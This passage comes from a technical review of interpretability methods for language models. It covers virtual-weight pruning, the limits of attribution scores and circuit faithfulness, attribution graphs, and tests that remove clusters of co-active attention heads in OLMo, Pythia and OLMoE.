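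An example with invented numbers shows how a large weight like this can have little effect. Suppose the weight to "utions" is 2 and the model gives that token a probability of 0.001. Removing the weight then lowers the loss by about 0.0009 nats (the unit of loss) each time "IN" occurs. Now suppose the weight to "E" is 1, and "E" has a probability of 0.2 and is correct a fifth of the time. Removing that weight raises the loss by 0.065 nats on average. The smaller weight is also 40 times as effective.

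In the actual model, the weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Other parts of the model lowered the score for "utions" enough that the large weight made little difference. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also in capitals.

This case is unusually clear because both ends of the link are tokens, so no auxiliary network is needed to tell whether "utions" follows "IN". The unused links in the 18-layer model, by contrast, join features found by an auxiliary network, so some of them could be a result of imperfect features.

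### Large weights that do help

Other large weights in the same model are useful. One feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights lead to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to the first bytes of Chinese characters, while its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". The largest positive weights were very helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness or helpfulness hardly changed the top of the list.

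A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, gives a more mixed result. Its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script, which were ineffective and harmful weights. Sorting by effectiveness moved them down but left some other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

Another feature's weights are misleading for a different reason. The feature fires strongly only on line breaks, mostly in repeated declarations in computer code, yet the direct weight from the line-break token is one of many weak positive weights. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Each position's direct input is active whenever the model reads that position, but a second input from positions, which arrives through attention, almost exactly cancels it.

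The feature receives most of its useful input through attention to earlier code. It receives similar input at other whitespace tokens, but their large negative weights usually keep it inactive. So the line-break token is present whenever the feature fires strongly, even though that token's weight is small. Correcting the largest weights for joint activity would not reveal that the two position inputs cancel, because both are present at the same time.

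### How many weights can go

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from least to most effective to see how much of the network was unnecessary. The intact model had a loss of 3.38 nats per token on new text, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

At every level of pruning, removing the smallest weights first did more damage than removing those with the least effect on real text first, so size was a worse guide to which weights to keep. Removing 99% of the weights leaves about as many as the original model has parameters, and performance was then much worse even when the weights with the largest effects were kept.

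Over about 537 million tokens, only 5% of weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero. But the other 95% don't necessarily join things that are active together in any useful sense. The model gives every output token at least a tiny probability, so even a weight to a token that never follows its source can have an effectiveness slightly above zero.

Helpfulness takes much longer to compute, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for random samples. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the great majority of the most effective ones were helpful. The most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones.

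In a larger sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, or an estimated 158 million in the whole model. Many of these help very little. Keeping 2.4% of all the weights would preserve an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect.

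Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would make the network much simpler, because so many of its weights are at least slightly helpful. They think a different set of features might need fewer links, and note that some of their transcoder's features still respond to several unrelated things. Their measurements require too much computation to apply to every kind of weight in the largest models. For those models, they suggest developing approximations that need less computation, such as ERA and TWERA, which both require activation data.

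## What attribution scores can and cannot say about a group of units

ERA and TWERA multiply each virtual weight by an average of activations over many tokens, while attribution scores apply to a single input. Researchers can use attribution scores to find about 200 neurons, out of 459,000 in a model, that are nearly enough for a grammar task. But the scores don't show which units are usually active together, and adding up the scores of a group's units can give the wrong answer about the group.

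### Activation times gradient

In symbols, the score for a unit with activation a and a chosen output y is

attribution = a × ∂y/∂a.

In a language model, y is often a *logit*, the score the model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. If y is a linear function of a, the attribution is exactly how much y would fall if a were set to zero.

Suppose y = 2a + c, where unit a has an activation of 3 and unit c is inactive. Unit b also has an activation of 3 but has no connection to y. The attributions are 6 for a and 0 for both b and c. Units a and b are active together on this input, but only a affects this output. Unit c would raise y if it were active, yet it gets the same score as b. We also can't tell from the zero why c is inactive. Its bias may be too low, the input may lack the pattern it responds to, or another unit may be suppressing it.

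The reverse inference is safer. If two units both have nonzero attributions on an input, both must be active on it. But a single input doesn't show how often they are active together.

A common variant replaces the activation with the activation minus the unit's activation on a second input. If c has an activation of 4 on the second input, its score is (0 − 4) × 1 = −4, meaning that c's inactivity lowers y by 4 compared with that input. The score doesn't show why c is inactive.

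### Units that can replace each other

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different from the effect of removing a unit. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x = 2. F stops rising once x reaches 1, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero at x = 2, but setting x to 0 would lower F from 1 to 0. In an example with a smooth function from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the attribution is 0.034, although removing the input changes the output by 0.993.

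*Integrated gradients* deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, often zero, to the actual value:

integrated attribution = a × (average of ∂y/∂a along the path).

Between 0 and 2, the gradient of F is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct for a single unit. The next table gives an example with two units. The scores are activation times gradient, and the last three columns give the change in y when one or both activations are set to zero.

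| Output y | a and b | Scores | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| max(a, b − 1) | 3 and 3 | 3 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| a − b | 5 and 5 | 5 and −5 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| a × b | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

In the first row, a + b is 2, above the cap of 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing either unit changes nothing because the other is enough to reach the cap, but removing both lowers y by 1. Integrated gradients help only if the path changes both units. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, they reach the cap halfway and each scores 0.5. If one rises while the other stays at 1, y is at the cap from the start and the rising unit scores zero.

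An attribution method can miss a backup unit even when its path changes both units. *IG2* (2024) uses the function in the second row, for which integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also give b a score of zero. But because of b, removing a lowers y by only 1 instead of 3.

Redundancy like this is common in attention. An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and carry the same information. Lowering one position's score moves its weight to the other, and the output stays the same. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of an output z with respect to the score of position j:

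∂z/∂(score of j) = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ),

where sₖ is the weight on position k and gₖ is the rate at which z changes with that weight. If all the positions with substantial weights have the same g, the gradient is close to zero however much the output depends on them as a group. Edin and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient as if the weights were spread more evenly, which approximates the effect of lowering several scores at once.

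Another remedy is to test in both directions. Most methods start with a normal run and disturb one connection at a time, which misses both units in the first row. Starting from a = b = 0 and restoring either unit raises y to 1, so the reverse test finds both. The reverse test fails in the last row, where restoring one unit leaves the product at zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined the two tests on GPT-2 Small in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. For the same number of connections, removing those found by the combined tests harmed performance more than removing those found by disturbance alone. The gap was largest for a gradient-based method. They also found that almost all interchangeable connections came from components with the same function.

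Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, measured the error that comes from ignoring redundancy in small transformers that sort numbers. Among components with large gradients whose individual removal seemed to matter little, removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye calls this a 14-fold difference, but that ratio compares a group with a single component. Ten trained copies had 35 such attention heads in total, so adding up the individual drops would predict a drop of roughly 11 points per copy, and the measured drop was about four times that. Ye ranked components by the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, a cruder measure than activation times gradient.

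### Units that oppose each other

If y = a − b and units a and b have scores of +5 and −5, the scores add up to zero although each unit has a large effect on y. Removing both units together also leaves y unchanged, so joint removal can't replace individual removal. Reporting a group's positive and negative totals separately is better than reporting their sum.

Effects can also cancel within a single unit's score, because a unit may raise the output directly and lower it by a similar amount through later layers. *AtP* (2024) reduces this cancellation by blocking the gradient at one later layer at a time, so the two effects don't cancel every time.

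### Two hundred neurons for a grammar task

Attribution works well when a later experiment tests the whole group it selects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used it to look for *circuits*, small parts of a model that are enough for a task. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The chosen output is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, and each sentence has a partner with the opposite subject ("The parent"). The pipeline has four steps:

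1. Run both sentences and calculate the difference in each neuron's activation at each token position.
2. Multiply this difference by the gradient of the output.
3. Average the scores over 300 pairs and keep the neurons with the highest averages.
4. On 40 new pairs, replace the activations of all the other neurons with their averages over a dataset, and measure the output again.

For the gradient they use *RelP*, which treats attention patterns, normalisation and part of each neuron's activation function as constants, fixed at their values on the current input. A gated neuron still multiplies two numbers that depend on the same input. This would count the contribution twice, as in the last row of the table, where two scores of 4 add up to twice the output, so RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, compared with the ten that Arora and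 colleagues used for integrated gradients. The final test runs on the original model, so these simplifications can't make a bad circuit score well on it.

They judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)).

m(circuit) is the average output when only the circuit's neurons keep their own activations, m(all) is the output of the intact model, and m(none) is the output when every neuron has its average activation. *Completeness* uses the same formula for the neurons outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

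The second measure, completeness, shows whether a circuit leaves out redundant units. In the first row of the table, units a and b each have a faithfulness of 1 on their own. A circuit that contains only a therefore has a completeness of 1, the worst possible result, while a circuit with both units has a completeness of 0.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, averaged over four types of sentence. Circuits built from the individual numbers in the feed-forward layers' outputs had to be about 100 times as large. The connections were less sparse. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 of up to 500,000 possible connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

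The 200 neurons don't have to be active together. One neuron might fire only on singular subjects and favour "is", while another fires only on plural subjects and favours "are". These two would never fire together on the same subject, but both would get high scores, because the activity of each changes between the paired sentences in a way that favours the correct verb.

### Grouping neurons by their contributions

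Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution to select 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. They chose the factor separately for each group, so the result shows only that some factor has the expected effect.

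A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the grouping. For each prompt, it describes a neuron by two lists of scores: how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It treats two neurons as similar if both lists are similar, and counts negative similarities as zero, which keeps neurons with opposite effects apart. With 64 clusters, 0.0% of neuron pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10.3% for k-means on the same lists.

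Setting the activations of one cluster, labelled "Dallas Texas", to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Removing most other clusters had little effect on the top answers. These clusters may be unimportant, or other clusters may be able to replace them, and removing one cluster at a time can't show which is true.

### Comparing attribution methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. It measures average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes (CPR, higher is better) and the average distance of faithfulness from 1 (CMD, lower is better). The best methods were attribution and directly learning which parts of the model to keep.

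CPR and CMD differ in how they count units that lower the output. If y = a − b, with a = 5 and b = 2, the full output is 3. A circuit containing only a gives 5, so its faithfulness is 5/3, or about 1.67. Leaving out b improves CPR but worsens CMD. A method can therefore have a high CPR partly because it leaves out such units.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores of four methods on three model-task pairs. CPR rose from 1.59 for a strong single method to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03. The resulting circuits produced the correct answer more strongly, but on average they were no closer to the full model's behaviour.

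On the benchmark's tasks for Llama 3.1, RelP averaged a CMD of 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method and far better than the 0.74 from random selection. RelP's advantage for neurons therefore doesn't clearly extend to the benchmark's larger components, which are whole attention heads and feed-forward layers.

The choice of attribution method may matter less for the highest-scoring neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of grammar in Pythia-1b, found that RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. But the researchers used RelP to choose the candidates for that circuit, so the result can't show how many important neurons RelP misses.

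### What averaging over prompts hides

Attributions averaged over a class or a set of prompts don't show which units contributed on the same input, and neither do averaged activations. Positive and negative attributions can also cancel. If a unit's attribution to the label "3" is +4 on half the images and −4 on the other half, its average is zero. Its average absolute value is 4, so reporting both averages reveals the cancellation.

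ADAG compares neurons' attribution scores on each prompt and then averages the similarities, rather than averaging each neuron's scores first. The average includes only the prompts that two neurons share, meaning those where both are in the circuit. Two neurons that share one prompt out of 50 can therefore be as similar as two that share all 50. The clusters group neurons that have the same role when both contribute, even if that rarely happens.

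Differences in attribution between prompts can also poorly predict the effect of changing a cluster. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt about leftover pills, to which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes responds with dangerous medical advice. Across 150 variants of the prompt, they correlated each cluster's attribution with the rate of harmful answers. Then they set the cluster's activations to zero, or doubled them, on the original prompt, where the rate was 28%.

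| Cluster's label | Neurons | Correlation with harmful answers | Rate at zero | Rate when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

Setting a cluster's activations to zero changed the rate of harmful answers in the direction its correlation suggests for the first two clusters, but in the opposite direction for the other three. The "urgent medication reminders" cluster had higher attributions on prompts with fewer harmful answers, yet there were no harmful answers when its activations were set to zero. Arora and colleagues think this cluster is responsible for following instructions in general. Prompts also differ in many ways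 at once, so a correlation across prompts can reflect something other than the cluster's own effect.

### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows how active features contribute to one another as well as to the output. Ameisen and colleagues build one for each prompt, using the features of a cross-layer transcoder. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the linear routes from s to t on that prompt, including those through attention. For each active feature, the incoming edges add up to its value before the activation function. A graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while explaining 20% less of the behaviour.

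The graphs have several limits:

- **Fixed attention patterns.** Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the reason why the model attended to that word.
- **Inactive features.** Features for known people can suppress features for "can't answer". The suppressed features are missing from the graph because they are silent, even if their silence is why the model answers. Comparing a famous name with an invented one can reveal them.
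- **Reconstruction error.** The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model's activations perfectly, so the graph contains error nodes with no inputs of their own. For one request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

A graph can also match the model's output while describing a different mechanism from the model's. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the model, their predictions of the effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

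Later work has partly repaired the first limit. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one at the position that is looking and one at the position it looks at. Apart from bias and error terms, each pair contributes

(activation of the first) × (activation of the second) × (a fixed weight).

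Unlike an ordinary edge, this term is zero unless both features are active. With about 100 active features at each position, there are about 10,000 pairs to consider. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge, to find out which heads need explaining.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' calculation of where to attend, Claude predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they also kept the other heads' attention fixed. This suggests that other heads normally compensate.

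The method explains a head's score for each position, but the head's final attention weights also depend on how those scores compare across positions. Researchers still have to look by hand for features that keep a head from attending elsewhere. Error nodes also remain a problem. For a multiple-choice question, the method showed that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid much of how the model computed that feature.

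### Choosing a measure

The practical rule is to match the measure to the question:

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Do the units fire on the same inputs? | Joint firing rate and φ |
| Which classes does the group respond to? | Class-averaged activations, compared with random groups |
| Which units raised or lowered this output on this input? | Attribution, with positive and negative totals kept separate |
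| Why is a unit silent? | Its incoming contributions, compared with those on a similar input that activates it |
| Can the units replace each other? | The effect of removing them one at a time and together |
| Does the network need this group in particular? | The effect of removing the group, compared with removing similar random groups |

Attribution can score every neuron in one backward pass, so it is a good way to choose candidates for removal. Testing every pair in a circuit of 200 neurons would require removing 19,900 pairs, and there would be far too many larger groups to test. Researchers can use weight similarity and co-activation to find possible duplicates and remove those together first. The search should include units with low scores, because two duplicates can both score low even when the network needs one of them.

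## Attention heads that are active together, tested by removing them

Units can be active on the same inputs without working together. One way to test whether they work together is to remove them as a group, as Hod and colleagues did with clusters in image classifiers. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, did the same with attention heads in three language models. In two of the models, removing a cluster of heads that were active together did more damage than removing random heads. In the third, a mixture-of-experts model, removing such a cluster lowered the loss.

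### Three explanations for joint activity

Xu separates three reasons why a group of heads might be active together:

- *A shared function.* The heads jointly do something that the model needs, so removing them should harm its predictions.
- *A shared driver.* The same thing activates all the heads, such as a pattern in the input, but they add little or duplicate what other parts supply. Removing them should make little difference.
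- *Cancelled contributions.* The heads push the output in a similar direction and the rest of the network compensates. Removing them might even help.

A removal test can't always tell whether heads are active together because they share a function or because they share a driver. Heads that share a function can look unimportant if other heads can replace them. Removing heads that share a driver can cause damage even if they don't work together, because each might do a different useful job.

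### From attention patterns to clusters

Xu measures a head's activity at a position in a text by its largest attention weight there. A head that puts 90% of its attention on one token scores 0.9, whichever token it is, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens scores 0.005. This measures how focused a head is, not how much it adds to the hidden state. Li, Han and colleagues measured the length of a head's output vector instead, which is closer to activity in the usual sense.

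Xu recorded this number at one position in each of 2,000 texts, using two sets of texts from an earlier paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). One set is synthetic. In each of its texts, a random pair of tokens A and B appears once, A appears again at the end, and the model should predict B. The other set is natural text, measured at positions where the next token has already appeared.

A head counts as on (+1) in a text if its activity is above its own median over the 2,000 texts, and off (−1) otherwise. So each head is on in half of the texts, and two independent heads are both on in a quarter of them.

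Xu then fits a *pairwise Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives every combination of on and off states a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the state of head i, hᵢ adjusts for how often it is on, and the first sum runs over all pairs of heads. The *coupling* Jᵢⱼ is positive if heads i and j tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states, given the states of all the other heads.

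For example, suppose head A has a coupling of 0.55 with head B and with head C, while B and C have no coupling. A then correlates at 0.5 with each of the others. B and C correlate at 0.25 and are both on in 31% of texts, but only because both are coupled to A. The Ising model includes A, so it gives B and C a coupling of zero. If A were a neuron or a pattern in the input instead of a head, the model would not include it, and B and C would get a coupling of about 0.26. So the method can rule out a shared driver only if the driver is one of the heads.

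Xu estimates the couplings by using logistic regression to predict each head's state from the states of all the others. Spectral clustering then groups heads with large couplings, whether positive or negative, so a cluster can include heads that alternate. In one five-head cluster from OLMo 1B, however, all ten couplings were positive.

The choice of cluster also depends on labels from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. A head gets a label such as "previous token" or "first token" if it attends to that position at least 30 times as much as it would if its attention were spread evenly. Xu picked the number of clusters that best matched these labels, then chose one cluster for its size, its isolation from other heads and the consistency of its labels.

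### Features that belong together without firing together

The method comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), who used it in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* to group autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that a concept with many values, such as temperature, is often spread over many features that each cover part of the range. A feature for cold weather and one for hot weather belong to the same concept but seldom fire together. Their coupling is strongly negative, so the method groups features by the size of the coupling and ignores its sign.

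Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity scores on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings and the rate at which one feature fires when another does separated the three concepts most clearly. Neither the cosine between the features' outgoing directions nor Pearson's correlation separated them. Features that cover different parts of a concept needn't have similar directions, so weight similarity can be a poor indicator of shared meaning as well as of joint activity.

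Bhalla and colleagues judged each group by whether it reproduced the structure of a concept in the model's activations, and didn't test the groups by removing them. They call the grouping unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing.

The Ising model has less of an advantage for attention heads. Its hᵢ terms can account for the very different rates at which autoencoder features fire, but the median split already makes all heads equally active. In the two ordinary models, Xu found that a simpler score, the mutual information between two heads' states, matched the labels about twice as well.

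### Removing clusters from two ordinary models

Xu set the outputs of a cluster's heads to zero and measured three things on the same texts: the loss, the accuracy of the top prediction, and the logit of the correct token. For comparison, Xu did the same with five random sets of the same number of heads. The z-score is the cluster's effect minus the average random effect, divided by the standard deviation of the five random effects.

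| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change, random sets | Accuracy | Change in correct token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 0.010 → 0.0025 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | not reported | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 0.278 → 0.104 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 0.279 → 0.211 | −3.00 |

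The clearest damage is in OLMo 1B on natural text, where the model lost more than half of its correct predictions. Loss rose less than it did for the same model on synthetic text, but the z-score was 36 instead of 1.8. The z-score was inflated because the random sets all had nearly the same effect on natural text, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.69. Xu warns against reading the z-score of 36 as the strongest effect.

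With only five controls per cluster, a random set of heads would do more damage than all of its controls one time in six. But removing each of the four clusters raised the loss more than removing any of its controls, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,300 times if the tests were independent. So the clusters probably differ from the random sets, though joint activity may not be the reason.

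Their position in the model is another possible reason. The ten OLMo heads are all in the first two of 16 layers, and every later layer depends on the output of these two. Xu's general procedure draws random heads from the whole model, so a random set of ten would contain only about one head from those layers. The synthetic tests used controls from the same layers, as *Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends, and the clusters stood out much less.

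The choice of which layers to draw random heads from can make a large difference. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing 25 random heads from Pythia-160m reduced its ability to copy repeated text by 6.9% when the heads came from anywhere outside the group under test, and by 27.4% when they came from the same layers as that group.

Choosing clusters by their labels may also have favoured heads that do something important. Comparing each cluster with random heads with the same labels and from the same layers would isolate the effect of joint activity. Xu tested only one cluster for each model and set of texts, so the results don't show what removing a typical cluster would do.

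The synthetic task gives weak evidence for another reason. Before any removal, OLMo 1B had a loss of 9.47 on it, which is worse than the 9.20 from guessing evenly among the task's 9,900 tokens. After the removal, its correct answers fell from 20 in 2,000 to five. Removing the five heads also raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in their layer. Xu concludes that the five account for essentially all of the layer's contribution. Another possibility is that the other 11 heads make the model's predictions worse when the five are missing.

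### A lower logit with almost the same loss

In Pythia 1B on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.0 but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers partly rebuild what the removed heads supplied. There is a simpler explanation, because the loss depends on how the correct token's logit compares with the others:

loss = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z_correct

Here zₖ is the logit of token k. If every logit fell by 3, the probabilities and the loss would stay the same. The correct token's logit fell by 3.0 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95 on average. The logits of competing tokens therefore fell about as much, so the drop in the correct token's logit doesn't show that these heads favoured that token in particular.

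The drop in accuracy from 0.279 to 0.211 is better evidence of damage, because adding the same amount to every logit can't change which token ranks first. Xu recommends using the correct token's logit as the main measure. This measure would be more informative if the logits of the strongest competing tokens were subtracted from it.

### When routing changes which heads are active together

The same heads, with the same weights, can form different clusters on different texts. In each of Xu's models, agreement between the clusters from synthetic text and those from natural text was at most 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance.

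This dependence on the input may be stronger in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion. Each layer has 64 groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. This choice changes the hidden state that later attention heads receive. Two heads could tend to be active together when the router chooses some experts and at different times when it chooses others. Over all texts, these tendencies could cancel out, as they did over the two classes in Fischer and colleagues' artificial task.

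On natural text, OLMoE's clusters matched the head labels with a score of only 0.006, compared with 0.20 for OLMo 1B and 0.35 for Pythia 1B. Xu therefore sorted the texts into four groups by their routing and fitted an Ising model to each. In one group of 637 texts, the score rose to 0.191. Xu also divided the texts into four groups at random ten times. The best group in each random division scored 0.085 on average, so the routing result was 3.05 standard deviations above chance.

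So sorting the texts by routing recovered a pattern that was hidden in the full set. But texts with similar routing probably also have similar content, so sorting them by subject or current token instead would help show whether the routing itself matters.

The 3.05 also measures how well all the clusters together matched the labels, not how well the cluster that Xu removed matched them. That cluster had 22 heads in eight layers, and only two of those heads had labels.

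Removing the 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on the 637 texts and by 1.25 on the others. Removing random sets of heads lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise, which varies with the routing and makes the model perform worse. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam and colleagues, 2025) also finds heads that interfere with a task. It learns how far to turn each head up or down in Llama 3 models, and classifies heads as helping, interfering or irrelevant.

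But the three measures give conflicting results for OLMoE. On the 637 texts, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52 and accuracy fell by 0.017. Xu counts the drop in the logit as a change in the wrong direction, although such a drop counts as damage under the criteria for the other models. On the remaining texts, all three measures improved, with accuracy up by 0.012.

The loss can also fall without better answers if the model becomes less confident. When a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.0001, its loss is 9.2. If removing heads flattens the predictions and raises that probability to 0.001, the loss falls to 6.9, even if the top answer is still wrong. OLMoE's loss averaged 7.65 on the texts outside the group, so confident mistakes may have been common. Random removals lowered the average loss on natural text in all three models, which fits this explanation. Rescaling the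 logits to the best overall level of confidence, both before and after removal, would test this explanation.

### Attention patterns that appear before or after their function

Xu also removed heads at earlier stages of training. After 2 billion tokens of training, the heads in OLMo 1B that would later focus on the first token did not yet do so, but removing them still lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. After 1 billion tokens, the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B already attended to the previous token 74 times as much as the baseline, but removing them lowered the loss and hardly changed accuracy.

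These results are also a reason to be cautious about the clusters, because the activity measure and the labels both come from attention patterns. A head can develop a sharp pattern before the model depends on it, or only afterward.

Zeroing a head can also exaggerate its importance, because it removes the head's average output, which later layers may rely on as a constant, as well as the part that varies from text to text. Xu acknowledges this but didn't test other ways of removing heads. The evidence so far comes from one author and three models of about 1 billion active parameters.

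### Testing whether heads work together

Xu removed each cluster only as a whole. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* also removes parts of a group, which gives better evidence about whether the group's members depend on each other. The paper groups the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by connection weights alone and replaces each removed head's output with its average instead of zero.

The test text is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. GPT-2 Small has a loss of about 12.6 on the first block and 0.2 on the copy. In the paper, Richard Zhe Wang chose a group of 30 heads because it contained the model's five main *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came next. Removing all 30 eliminated 94.7% of the improvement between the two blocks, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads from the same layers.

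| Heads removed | Improvement destroyed |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| One previous-token head | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
| Previous-token head and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

If the previous-token head and the other 24 contributed independently, removing all 25 would destroy about 15% of the improvement. The actual loss is almost five times as large, so these heads can largely replace each other. Nam and colleagues likewise found that the role of a single head depends on the other heads.

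The group was chosen using weights, so its success doesn't show that its heads are active together. For neurons in the same model, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* measures activity directly. It finds 2,066 pairs in which the earlier neuron's outgoing weights and the later neuron's incoming weights have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. The median absolute correlation of their activity was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Very strongly connected neurons thus tended to have related activity, but they make up only about one in 300,000 of the possible pairs, and the absolute correlation also counts pairs in which one neuron's activity falls as the other's rises.
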